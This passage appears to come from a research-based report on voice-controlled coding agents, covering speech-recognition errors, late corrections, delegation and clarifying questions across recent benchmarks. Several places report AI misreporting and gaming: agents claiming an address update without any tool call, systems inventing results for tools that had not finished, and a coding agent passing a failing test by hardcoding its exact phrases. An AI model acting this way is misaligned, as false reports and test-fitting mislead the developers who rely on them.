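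For questions in four Indian languages mixed with English code terms, error rates were mostly between 40% and 70% before repair, which usually lowered them considerably. But for Tamil questions about PHP, a language for websites, the rate in one data set rose from 50.2% to 68.1% after repair. Havare and colleagues produced the audio with a speech synthesiser, so the results don't reflect the hesitations and background noise of real speech.

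Finding code is a much smaller job than changing it. A search can succeed even if dictation drops a word or two from the question, but an agent that edits files may need every file name and condition.

### What speech costs an agent

*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how speech recognition affects the results of computer-using agents. People spoke the instructions for tasks from two existing tests of these agents, producing 31.82 hours of speech. A recogniser turned each recording into text, which was passed unchanged to an agent. The agent stayed the same while the recogniser varied, so differences in the results came from the speech side, apart from random variation between runs.

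The first test, OSWorld, has tasks on a graphical desktop. Five people read each of 351 instructions aloud, and half of the recordings were shorter than about 12 seconds. An agent using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 61.76% with written instructions. With speech and no further help, its score was about three to six points lower, ranging from 55.44% with a Qwen recogniser to 58.87% when a Gemini model was given the audio directly.

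The success rate of a weaker agent, built on the small open model Qwen-3.5-9B, fell from 41.71% to 36.69% with a speech recogniser called Parakeet. The stronger agent lost a similar number of points with the same recogniser, but it started from a higher success rate, so it lost about an eleventh of its successes, compared with about an eighth for the weaker agent.

The choice of recogniser mattered far more on the second test, WildClawBench, which has 60 command-line tasks with long instructions full of file names and paths. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and scored 40.75% with the original written text. For the spoken conditions, Chiba and colleagues used synthetic speech because running the agent on all ten human recordings of each task would have cost ten times as much. They also tried giving the recogniser a list of terms from the files the agent could see, a longer version of Claude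 Code's hints, and separately tried having GPT-5.4 repair the transcript using similar context.

| Recogniser | No help | Context terms | Repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 24.20% | 25.28% | 25.32% | 25.03% |
| Gemini | 40.84% | 43.15% | 37.32% | 38.68% |

The agent did as well with Gemini as the speech recogniser as it did with written text, but it lost about two fifths of its score with Parakeet. Gemini is a general language model that accepts audio, so it may have learned how file paths normally look, which would help it transcribe one that someone spells out. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

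Context terms and transcript repair made little difference by comparison. Context terms added one or two points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Repair raised Parakeet's score by about a point and lowered Gemini's by three and a half. That drop may also be chance, but it is plausibly real, because a good transcript has few errors to repair and the repairing model can introduce new ones.

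Chiba and colleagues chose in advance the tasks with the most relevant material in the agent's files. On 15 of these, repair raised the score with Parakeet from 40.60% to 52.45%. Across all 50 tasks in this comparison, the score barely changed, from 22.64% to 22.68%. If both figures come from the same runs, scores on the other 35 tasks must have fallen by about five points on average. Chiba and colleagues say that variation between the agent's runs hides a real improvement in the transcripts. They may be right, but these figures give developers little reason to switch on repair for every request. Repair seems most promising when the project's own files contain the names that the recogniser got wrong.

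### Which measure predicts success

Chiba and colleagues also asked whether a transcript alone can predict how well the agent will do. They split the instructions into 549 separate "intentions", such as a file to use or a condition to respect, and a language model judged whether each one survived in the transcript. They then used the original test's scoring rules to calculate the score a perfect agent would get by carrying out exactly the surviving intentions. Their main measure, native projection, is that score as a share of the full score.

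The shop's request has three intentions: use the smaller model, keep the large one for refunds, and hold the deployment until the tests pass. Suppose a grader gives half the marks for each of the first two, but no marks if the agent deploys too early. The table shows how four measures would rate a transcript that leaves out "don't". It also shows the correlation Chiba and colleagues found between each measure and the agent's scores on WildClawBench. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

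| Measure | Request without "don't" | Correlation with agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Words right (1 − word error rate) | 95.2% | 0.220 |
| Share of intentions kept | 67% | 0.349 |
| Intentions weighted by their average contribution to the marks | 50% | 0.399 |
| Native projection | 0% | 0.466 |

The third measure uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The deployment condition gets half the weight because neither of the other intentions scores anything without it. Native projection goes further and gives zero, as the grader would.

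Word error rate accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the agent's scores (0.220 squared), and native projection for about 22%. Neither could come near 100%, since some tasks are harder than others and the agent can fail even with a perfect transcript. The correlations exclude the ten safety tasks, where mishearing a harmful request can improve the score. GPT-5.6 Luna both judged the transcripts and acted as the agent, so it may have misread garbled sentences the same way in both roles, which would make native projection look somewhat better than it is.

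Simpler measures do well enough for choosing between recognisers. When Chiba and colleagues averaged the results for each of the ten set-ups, the correlation for word error rate rose to 0.514. An existing measure, which checks whether questions about the content can still be answered correctly from the transcript, reached 0.916. Ten averages is a small sample, but a company comparing recognisers could reasonably use a measure of that kind. The shop's developer, however, needs to know whether the recogniser got this one sentence right, and an average is almost no help with that.

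### Scripts and ordinary speech

Everyone in Talk2Agent had to read from a script. GPT-5.4 had adapted the scripts from written instructions, with file names and symbols spelled out in words. On WildClawBench, the median recording lasted almost two minutes and a quarter lasted more than three and a half, but Claude Code stops recording after two minutes. Few developers would dictate for that long or read out a long file path. Chiba and colleagues acknowledge that people would leave out such details, paraphrase them or settle them in conversation.

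Real dictation could be easier for an agent than the Talk2Agent test suggests, because people avoid the words that recognisers find hardest. It could also be harder, because a recogniser that removes false starts could remove a correction. For example, a developer who is thinking aloud might say "move the support bot to the smaller model, no, wait, only the chat one". The scripts in Talk2Agent contain complete instructions that somebody had worked out in writing, whereas a person speaking to an agent is often still deciding what to ask for.

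## How people talk to an agent while it works

Dictation suits a developer who knows exactly what to ask for. The shop's developer might remember the exception for refunds only after the agent has opened the settings file, or might want to know why a test is failing while the agent is still fixing it. With live voice, they can raise either one immediately, because the conversation continues while the agent works. But they can also change their mind after the agent has acted on the earlier request.

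### From a chain of models to full duplex

The older design for spoken conversation is a chain of models, often called a cascade. A speech recogniser transcribes what the person said, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says it was slow and could lose information between the models. A plain transcript leaves out tone of voice, for example. A cascade is fairly easy to inspect, though, because when the agent does the wrong thing, a developer can read the transcript to see whether the recogniser or the language model made the mistake.

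A chain also has to decide when the person has finished talking. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that OpenAI's earlier systems did this with small models called turn detectors. These cut the speaker off if they decided too early and made the system feel sluggish if they decided too late. ChatGPT's second voice system, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio in a single model but still waited for silence before answering, so a pause for thought could end the turn.

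A full-duplex model takes in the person's audio while it produces its own. An early example is Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024. It uses a codec, a program that compresses sound, to turn audio into tokens like those of a text model. As Xu and colleagues describe it, Moshi models two streams of these tokens in parallel, one for the user's speech and one for its own, alongside a text stream that its makers call an inner monologue. If the user talks over Moshi, the new sounds enter the user's stream and can affect the next tokens Moshi produces. The reported delay is about 160 milliseconds in theory and 200 in practice. Moshi could hold a conversation but had no tools, so it couldn't have edited a settings file.

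GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, is also full-duplex. The model chooses many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks and stay quiet when the user needs a moment.

Full duplex doesn't make a system better at everything. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviews 136 works on spoken interaction and concludes that a system's architecture constrains how people can deploy it but doesn't determine its results. In one tutorial it cites, a well-built chain began to speak after 755 milliseconds, while the self-hosted single-model systems were too slow for live conversation. A chain can also be more accurate. Xu and colleagues report that, on 900 tool-calling cases, a full-duplex model called DuplexSLA reached 85.56% accuracy with a delay of 0.65 seconds, while a chain reached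 91.33% with a delay of 2.77 seconds. The extra two seconds would feel awkward in small talk, but a developer who is about to change what customers see would probably accept them.

### Handing the work to another agent

A model that must respond within a fraction of a second has little time to reason, and editing a project can take many minutes. OpenAI addresses this by having GPT-Live keep up the conversation and delegate slower work to a separate model in the background, which at launch was GPT-5.5.

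OpenAI opened the system to outside developers in September 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Developers choose the backend, which can be GPT-6 Astra, another company's model, or a complete coding agent. In OpenAI's sample code, the agent is Codex. When GPT-Live-1 delegates a question, the application sends Codex a prompt with the conversation's context and instructions to answer from the project's files in two short spoken sentences. Codex runs its usual loop. The application then returns the answer with an identifier for that delegation, and GPT-Live-1 can work it into the conversation.

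The sample gives Codex read-only access and never lets it pause to ask for approval. With these settings, Codex could tell the developer which model the support bot uses, but it couldn't switch the bot to another model until the shop widened the permissions.

Part of a request can also get lost when the voice model delegates it. In the system that the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes, the voice model writes a self-contained objective for the backend. This objective should include all the relevant constraints, because the backend doesn't automatically receive the conversation or the voice model's memory. If the objective reads "switch the support bot to the smaller model, except for refunds", the coding agent won't receive the instruction to wait for the tests, even if the voice model heard every word correctly. Measuring the word error rate would not reveal this omission.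 OpenAI advises developers to check each stage separately: what the user meant, what the voice model delegated, which tools ran, what state they left behind, and what the user finally heard.

OpenAI brought GPT-Live to its desktop app on 23 July 2026 as ChatGPT Voice. Forlini reports that it works with Codex and that users can open it from other programs with a keyboard shortcut. Users can start several tasks in one conversation. In OpenAI's example, a user planning a work trip asks it to check their calendar, search their inbox for flight changes and prepare notes for their meetings, then makes coffee while agents do the work.

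The code editor Cursor added something similar on 6 November, according to Cursor's *Voice Chat with Agents* (2026). Its voice agent runs on Grok Voice, a rival to GPT-Live. It talks with the user and passes coding work to the agent in the user's chat. While that agent works, the user can ask about its progress or the changes in a diff, search earlier messages and calls, or switch between several workers on a project. Dictation is a separate feature with its own button.

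Cursor's coding agent also speaks short progress notes and a brief answer when it finishes, and the user usually hears these instead of the full written reply. This suits someone away from the screen, but a developer who hears "refund routing is in and the tests pass" might miss a line in the written reply about a test the agent had to change.

Redirecting work is harder than asking about it, because the system has to match the new instruction to the right task. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a system that keeps a record for every task and marks it as queued, running, completed, failed or cancelled. The system attaches anything the user adds later to that record instead of starting a new task. Without this link, a follow-up like "only the chat version, not email" could start a second agent working on the same settings file as the first.

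### A correction that arrives late

Suppose the agent has begun editing and the developer says, "No, keep refunds on the small one too." How hard this correction is to make depends on what the system has already committed to.

Xu and colleagues write t_end for the estimated time at which the speaker finishes and t_commit for the time at which the system crosses the commitment boundary and starts to rely on its reading of the speech. A system can start preparing before t_end as long as it can discard that work. One system they cite predicts the end of a turn up to 2.56 seconds ahead and starts composing its reply early, which cuts the average wait by about half a second but requires 28.4% extra computation for its guesses. A system can also delay t_commit until after t_end, for example to ask whether "the support bot" includes email.

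| When the correction arrives | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Before the voice model delegates | Change the request. Nothing else depends on it yet. |
| The coding agent has a plan but has not edited anything | Cancel any waiting edit for refunds and revise the plan. |
| The agent has edited the settings | Remove the refund rule, keep the smaller model as the default, update the tests and run them again. |
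| The new version is live | Deploy a corrected version, and perhaps check refund conversations from the time in between. |

The third case is easy to get wrong because the developer withdraws only part of the request. If the agent restores its saved copy of the settings file, it removes the refund rule but also undoes the switch to the smaller model, which the developer still wants. The earlier test results no longer count either, because those tests passed on software that sent refunds to the large model. The test with the customer who wrote "I want my money back" now checks for behaviour the developer no longer wants, so the agent has to change or delete it, though deleting it before the correction would have been cheating.

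A system also has to distinguish between a user who wants to stop the work and one who only wants to stop the speech. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice system with a separate component for coordinating tasks. Stopping the voice holds back announcements while every task keeps running, whereas cancelling invalidates one version of one task and stops the worker carrying it out. In *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime*, a cancellation needs its own control message and a confirmation from the program that does the work. This separation seems sensible, because people interrupt each other all the time and rarely want all work to stop. But a developer who interrupts the agent may assume that it has stopped editing as well.

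Speech waiting to be played can also be out of date by the time the user hears it. The sentence "refunds will stay on the large model" may still be in a buffer when the developer corrects the agent. *Jarvis* labels all audio with a number that goes up whenever playback stops, and discards any audio that arrives with an old number. It also records how much of each message the user's device played. If the developer interrupts after "the tests passed", the system marks the report as partly heard and keeps the rest.

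None of this reverses an action outside the system, but an agent can limit the damage by releasing its actions in small pieces. Xu and colleagues describe a robot, MIRA, that plans its movements ahead but sends its motors only a short stretch at a time, which it can still cancel. A coding agent can similarly edit a copy of the software and leave deployment until last.

### Hesitation and self-correction

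People also correct themselves mid-sentence. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems on 100 recordings from 12 speakers. The speakers acted out requests in their own words, so the recordings include pauses, fillers and changes of mind. The systems had to call simulated tools, such as a flight search, and a task counted as complete only if the system called exactly the expected tools with every argument correct. Pass@1 is the share of tasks completed on a single attempt.

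| System | Pass@1, all recordings | With hesitations | With self-corrections | Tool calls before the speaker had finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 70% | 58.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 60% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 60% | 47.1% | 17.9% |
| Chain (Whisper, GPT-4o, synthesiser) | 45% | 60% | 17.6% | not given |
| Grok | 43% | 50% | 29.4% | 41.6% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 50% | 35.3% | 23.2% |

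Hesitations, meaning fillers combined with repeated words, did little harm, since every system scored at least as well on them as on the recordings overall. Self-corrections were harder for all six systems, and hardest for the chain. The samples are small, though. The self-correction scores are all consistent with a sample of 17 recordings (Lin and colleagues mention 21 such scenarios), so a single recording changes a score by about six points.

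One speaker asked for flights to Rome on 1 June, then changed the city to Milan and the date to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for Rome more than two seconds before the speaker had finished. The chain waited until the speaker had finished but still searched for Rome. Lin and colleagues attribute the chain's error to its speech recogniser, which finalised its transcript before the correction came. GPT-Realtime, Gemini Live 2.5 and Ultravox all searched correctly, but only GPT-Realtime also gave a correct spoken reply.

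Searching for the wrong flight does no harm, since the system can search again. If Gemini Live 3.1 had booked the flight at the same point, the user would have an unwanted ticket to Rome. It would therefore make sense for a system to look things up early but wait to make any lasting change until the speaker has clearly finished. Lin and colleagues treat the choice of when to commit to an action as an open problem.

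Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest system, at 4.25 seconds from the end of the request to the answer, compared with 6.89 for GPT-Realtime and 10.12 for the chain. It also failed to respond aloud most often, on 22 of the 100 requests, but in 86% of these cases it had called tools. A developer who hears nothing will probably repeat the request, and the agent might then do the work twice.

### Changing the request while tools are running

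Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 tests how agents respond when users change their minds before they finish making a request. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that come later, while the agent's tools are already running. A simulated user asked for five tasks at once, in everyday situations such as preparing for a journey. One tool took 60 seconds, another 15 and the other three 5 seconds each, so some results came back while others were pending. In the meantime, the user asked for one result first, withdrew one of the tasks or added a sixth.

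He et al. tested five commercial systems, including GPT-Live-1 with GPT-5.6 Terra as its backend and the October version of Grok Voice. They used 20 cases for each type of change.

| System | Gave the urgent result first | Left out the withdrawn task | Reported the added task | Reported all six results after an addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 55% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 75% |
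| GPT-Realtime-2 | 10% | 95% | 95% | 65% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 35% | 85% | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 75% | 90% | 100% | 50% |

When the user added a task, the systems usually handled it but often forgot an earlier one. They reported all results in 80% of cases on average when the request stayed the same, and in 59% after an addition. In most cases, GPT-Live-1 still reported results that the user had said they no longer wanted. Grok Voice and Gemini sometimes made up results for tools that had not finished, which would be a serious fault in an agent that reports whether tests have passed.

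GPT-Realtime-1.5, the oldest of the five models, coped best when users changed their requests. It was also the only one that called its tools one after another, so it was much slower to start them. This delay may explain the result, since some tasks may not have begun when the user changed the request, and a task is easier to change before it begins. He et al. did not test this explanation.

The paper's headline figures look much worse than the results in its table. GPT-Live-1's overall success rate for changed requests is only 15%, and no system exceeds 55% for reporting all results. The paper does not explain how it combines the types of change, but the figures are consistent with a strict rule that counts a scenario only if the system succeeds in all three versions of it. GPT-Realtime-2, for example, scored 10% overall because it almost never put the urgent result first, although it did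 very well on the other two versions.

The simulated user also interrupted spoken reports. After a plain request to pause, the systems resumed the report in 74% of cases on average. If the user asked a question in between, all the systems answered it, but they resumed the report in only 49% of cases. In these tests, GPT-Live-1 left out 3.5% of the items it should have reported, compared with 23% for the next best system and 79% for GPT-Realtime-2. One likely cause of omissions is that a system treats audio it has sent as audio the user has heard, which the playback records in *Jarvis* are meant to prevent.

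When the user asked how a task was going, the systems replied at least 92.5% of the time. This measure counts any reply, whether or not the progress report was true. In the test of withdrawn tasks, a system could pass by leaving the result out of its report, without having to undo anything. The shop's late correction is probably harder, because it requires an agent to reverse part of an edit and keep the rest.

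### Accents, noise and other people in the room

Most tests of voice agents don't check what the agent changed. Negi and colleagues found that only 13 of 91 inspect the resulting state or a record of executed actions. One of the 13, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026), tested voice agents on 278 simulated customer service calls for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The agents had to follow company policy, look up records and make changes such as exchanging an order. After each call, software compared the database with the correct final state, and a language model checked whether the agent had told the customer what it should have.

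The callers were simulated too. The language model GPT-4.1 decided what they would say, and a speech synthesiser spoke it. The simulation exchanged audio in steps of 200 milliseconds, and both sides could speak in the same step. In the clean condition, callers had American accents, there was no background noise, and nobody interrupted. The realistic condition added other accents, street noise, dropouts, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people.

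| System | Pass@1, clean audio | Pass@1, realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% |
| Google | 31% | 26% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in writing, but it can reason at length before it answers. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason this way, completed 54%, only three points more than the best voice system in clean audio. So a large part of the gap between text and voice in March seems to have come from the voice models' limited reasoning rather than from the sound.

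Ray and colleagues' analysis of 91 failed calls supports this. Mishearing was common, especially with names and email addresses, which agents got wrong even when the caller spelled them out. But faulty reasoning was at least as common. In one call, an agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool.

Ray and colleagues added one factor at a time to the shop's calls to separate the effects of realistic audio. Accents lowered the success rate by 10 points on average, interruptions and other turn-taking behaviour by 7, and noise by 4. Accents reduced the success rate of xAI's system from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, but barely changed Google's, so a developer with a strong accent could reasonably ignore the overall ranking and try the systems themselves. The accents came from a speech synthesiser, which may not reproduce how real speakers sound. Chance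 also affects the results, since xAI's system did better with all the difficulties together (39%) than with accents alone.

The realistic calls also contained sounds that an agent should ignore, such as a cough, an "mm-hmm" or a "hold on" meant for someone else. In March, no system reliably answered callers while also staying quiet when it should. OpenAI's system ignored only 6% of these sounds, averaged over the three kinds, compared with 54% for Google's and 57% for xAI's. But OpenAI's system responded every time it should have, whereas Google's failed to answer almost a third of the caller's turns. xAI's interrupted callers nearly once per turn.

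For a customer service agent, reacting to a cough is mostly a nuisance, but the risk is greater for an agent that can edit and deploy software in an office where other people are talking. *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which voice assistants mistook another person's interjection for a correction by the user. In the paper's example, a parcel is meant for fifteen Oak Street and a bystander says "fifty". The agent can hear both numbers perfectly and still send the parcel to the wrong house. At the shop, a colleague who says "just put everything on the small one" about something else could change where refunds go. Recognising who is speaking would help, but the agent would still need to know whether that person may give the instruction.

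Ivry and colleagues also propose a stricter way of scoring such mistakes. Suppose the agent orders delivery to the wrong address, the user notices, and the agent cancels the order and places the right one. The task would pass a test that only compares the final database, but they would count it as a failure because a wrong order went out first. For the shop, the stricter rule fits better once an agent can deploy, since customers may get answers from a wrong version before anyone corrects it.

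### Rising scores, and why they disagree

The March figures went out of date within weeks. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Sierra created the test and sells customer service agents. Most of the rise came in about two months, when xAI released Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, a voice model that reasons before it acts. The higher score from a reasoning model is consistent with the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1.

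By 30 October, Sierra's leaderboard showed GPT-Live-1 at 84.7% on English tasks, according to He and colleagues. GPT-5 had scored about the same using text in March. Delegation probably explains much of the gain, because the voice model no longer has to do the reasoning itself.

Another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, ranks the systems differently. SpaceXSI's announcement, *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), quotes Artificial Analysis' October scores as 86.9 for Grok Voice 3.0, 83.2 for GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra as the backend and 82.6 for Gemini 3.8 Live. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the scores come from an index that combines τ-Voice with a test of spoken reasoning, people's preferences in live conversations and success in completing tasks, all weighted equally.

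Published scores for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 range from 52.1% to 75.7%. Sierra gives it 67%. *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, a secondary source on besthub.dev, reports that it scored 52.1% when Artificial Analysis ran τ-Voice. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it at 75.7%. The June figure is almost certainly the index, because GPT-Realtime-2 rises even more between the two Artificial Analysis lists, from 39.8% to 77.2%. GPT-Realtime-2 also overtakes Grok in the June list, so a company could have picked either model depending on which list it read.

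The gap between 67% and 52.1% is harder to explain, since both evaluators describe a test with 278 tasks and neither gives a reason for the difference. Different settings for the model or the simulated caller could contribute, as could chance. The caller matters because its speech can be more or less clear and its reactions to mistakes can vary. In July, OpenAI ran its own version of the phone company tasks and replaced the standard caller with a customised one that ran on its latest reasoning models, so those results aren't comparable with Sierra's. The test has also changed, and Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its leaderboard, now lists τ-Voice 2.0.

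When a voice model delegates work to a backend model, the voice model's name alone doesn't identify the system that was tested. OpenAI's τ-Voice results for GPT-Live-1 used GPT-6 Astra as the backend, while He and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra. If the shop paired GPT-Live-1 with another, cheaper backend, neither set of results would show how well that combination works.

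## How agents change software and their own tools

A coding agent does much the same work whether the developer dictated the instruction or a live voice model passed it on. It finds the relevant files, makes a plan, edits the code, runs the tests, fixes any failures and shows what has changed. Each step leaves something for the developer to inspect, and the earlier the developer notices a misunderstanding, the less work it takes to fix.

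### From the first search to the diff

The shop's agent starts by searching the project for the name of the large model. Suppose the name appears in the settings for the support bot's chat version and in separate settings for its email version. The developer can see which files the agent opens. If it opens only the chat settings, it has in effect assumed, without asking, that "the support bot" means the chat version.

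The agent then makes a plan. Codex's harness has a planning tool, and Bolin shows that a call to it must contain the plan and can add an explanation. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. A plan for the shop might be to change the chat settings, add a refund rule, run the chat tests and deploy. The developer can read that in ten seconds and notice that email is missing and that the agent intends to deploy. They can type a correction without stopping the work, and Claude Code's model reads it as soon as the current tool calls finish. But the agent can depart from its plan, so the developer still has to check the result.

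The agent then edits the files. In the Codex app, each agent can work on an isolated copy of the code, which OpenAI says lets several agents change one project without conflicts. The developer can look at the changes while the agent works, or leave their own copy untouched until the agent finishes.

The test run prints a result, such as "41 passed, 1 failed", and the reason for the failure, which here is that the test got the small model instead of the large one. It also helps to check the command that started the tests, because "all tests pass" may refer only to the chat tests.

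The failed test is the one in which a customer writes "I want my money back". The agent revises its rule, runs the tests again and presents the diff. Lines with a minus sign are gone, and lines with a plus sign are new:

```diff
- model: large
+ model: small
+ use_large_model_if_message_contains:
+   - "refund"
+   - "money back"
```

All 42 tests now pass, but the diff shows that the refund rule is a list of two phrases and that the agent fixed the failure by adding the exact words from the test. A customer who writes "you charged me twice" will still get the smaller model. The developer can comment on the diff in the Codex app, for example to ask for a rule that depends on the topic of the conversation.

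### When to ask and when to guess

The agent shouldn't ask which file specifies the model, because it can check. It can also choose a name for the new rule, because the developer will see it in the diff and can quickly change it. But it should ask whether to deploy once the tests pass, because it can't tell from the files what the developer wants, and an unwanted deployment would reach customers.

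An agent can follow a simple rule and ask when p × c > q, where p is the chance that its guess is wrong, c is the loss from a wrong guess, and q is the loss from asking, both measured here in time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer doesn't want to deploy yet, and an unwanted deployment would take two hours to clean up. Guessing then wastes 24 minutes on average, while a spoken question might take ten seconds. But p is hard to estimate, and an agent that is wrongly sure of its interpretation won't ask.

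*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking questions helps coding agents. Its 100 tasks were based on real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and some of the materials. It could question a simulated client, a second language model that knew all the requirements. A third model checked the client's replies before the agent saw them. The agent then had to write the software without further contact, and it passed a task only if the software passed every acceptance test.

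Li and colleagues also ran two of the models on the same tasks without a client, giving them all the requirements at the start.

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | All requirements provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between no information and full information for Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. With a complete request, Luna reached 75%, compared with 67% for GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models when asking questions. With only 100 tasks, that difference could be chance.

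The effect would probably be smaller for the shop. The acceptance tests in SWE-Clar depend on details such as how to start the program and how to format its output. An agent can hardly guess these for new software, but in an existing project many of them are already in the code. The simulated client also knew every answer, whereas the shop's developer may not have thought about email yet.

Agents sometimes misunderstand requirements that the client has fully explained. In a separate run, Li and colleagues gave each agent 512 questions about what the clients wanted, and some of the wrong answers were about such requirements. When an agent answered correctly, its software met that requirement 86–91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34–68% when it answered incorrectly. A developer could therefore catch some misunderstandings by asking the agent to describe the refund rule in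 its own words before it starts, but would still miss some problems, since 6–8% of the requirements had a correct explanation and failing code.

The agents in SWE-Clar had instructions to ask about important details. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when to ask. They put three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements, into each of 300 coding and database tasks. Agents could send questions to a tool that answered only those addressing one of the gaps. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

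Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models on the coding tasks, solved 69.1% of them with full information and 9.4% when it had to decide what to ask. It asked about 35% of the gaps in the information. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. These drops exaggerate how bad the agents are at asking questions, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. For example, an agent with an independent 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four 1.5% of the time.

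Trinh and colleagues also penalised needless questions. Their score combines recall, the share of gaps the agent resolved, with precision, the share of its questions that were relevant:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives a score of 14.5%. So many questions would frustrate a developer, particularly if the agent asked them aloud.

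The models in this test date from early 2026, and newer ones may judge better. SWE-Clar's October results don't show whether they do, because its agents were told to ask. Trinh and colleagues found that training can improve the skill. A model with 32 billion weights asked better questions and solved more tasks after training on a reward based on this score. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other.

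The timing of an agent's questions also matters. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that looking first also helped older models. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code and then asked roughly four questions per task, while Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six straight away and got roughly as much information. The shop's agent could ask a useful question about email only after it found the second settings file. It should ask before it edits anything, if it can, though a failing test may raise a question that nobody could have foreseen.

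Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) or to get approval before an action (11%). Anthropic used Claude to classify the stops and cautions that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

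### How an agent gains a tool

To give a model a tool, a developer writes a schema, a short description in a fixed format that names the tool and its arguments. The shop could write one for choosing models:

```json
{
  "name": "set_bot_model",
  "description": "Choose which model answers one type of customer message.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "topic": { "type": "string", "enum": ["routine", "refund"] },
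      "model": { "type": "string", "enum": ["small", "large"] }
    },
    "required": ["topic", "model"]
  }
}
```

To use the tool, the model writes the name "set_bot_model" and a value for each argument, such as "refund" and "large". Separate code then receives the call and changes the settings.

That code can reject a call that asks for a "medium" model, because the schema allows only "small" and "large". It can't catch the mistake of pairing "refund" with "small", since both values are valid. This tool allows only four calls, while an agent that can run any command could change the settings in far more ways. A narrow tool allows fewer mistakes, but the shop has to predict what the agent will need.

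The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets different agents use the same tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). A program called a server offers the tools, and the harness connects to it as a client. The client requests a list of tools and receives a schema for each (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. If the call fails, for example because a date is in the past, the server returns an explanation that the model can use to try again.

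By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits almost half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The version released that month changes how a server gets a missing detail or a confirmation from the user during a call. The server returns a request for input, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this before running a query that would delete data. At the shop, a deployment tool could request a "yes" in the same way, regardless of how the model had understood the instruction about the tests.

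An MCP tool may not be covered by protections that the developer assumes apply to it. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, so each MCP server has to provide its own limits.

A skill gives an agent written know-how. Agent Skills, the site for the format, describes a skill as a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions. The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents. To save space in the context window, the agent starts by loading only the names and descriptions of its skills. It reads a skill's full instructions when a task matches its description, and opens the other files if it needs them.

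Anthropic developed the format and made it an open standard in December 2025. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" but also "quite heavily under-specified". The shop could write a skill for deploying the support bot, with a list of the tests to run and an instruction to wait for a person's answer afterwards. The developer would not have to explain "until the tests pass" each time. But a skill is only text, and the model can misread or overlook it like any other instruction.

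An agent that can run commands can also write its own tools. To check the refund rule, the shop's agent might write a script that sends a hundred made-up customer messages through the rule and lists those that go to the smaller model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which builds and changes its own tools while it works on a software problem.

### One task or every later task

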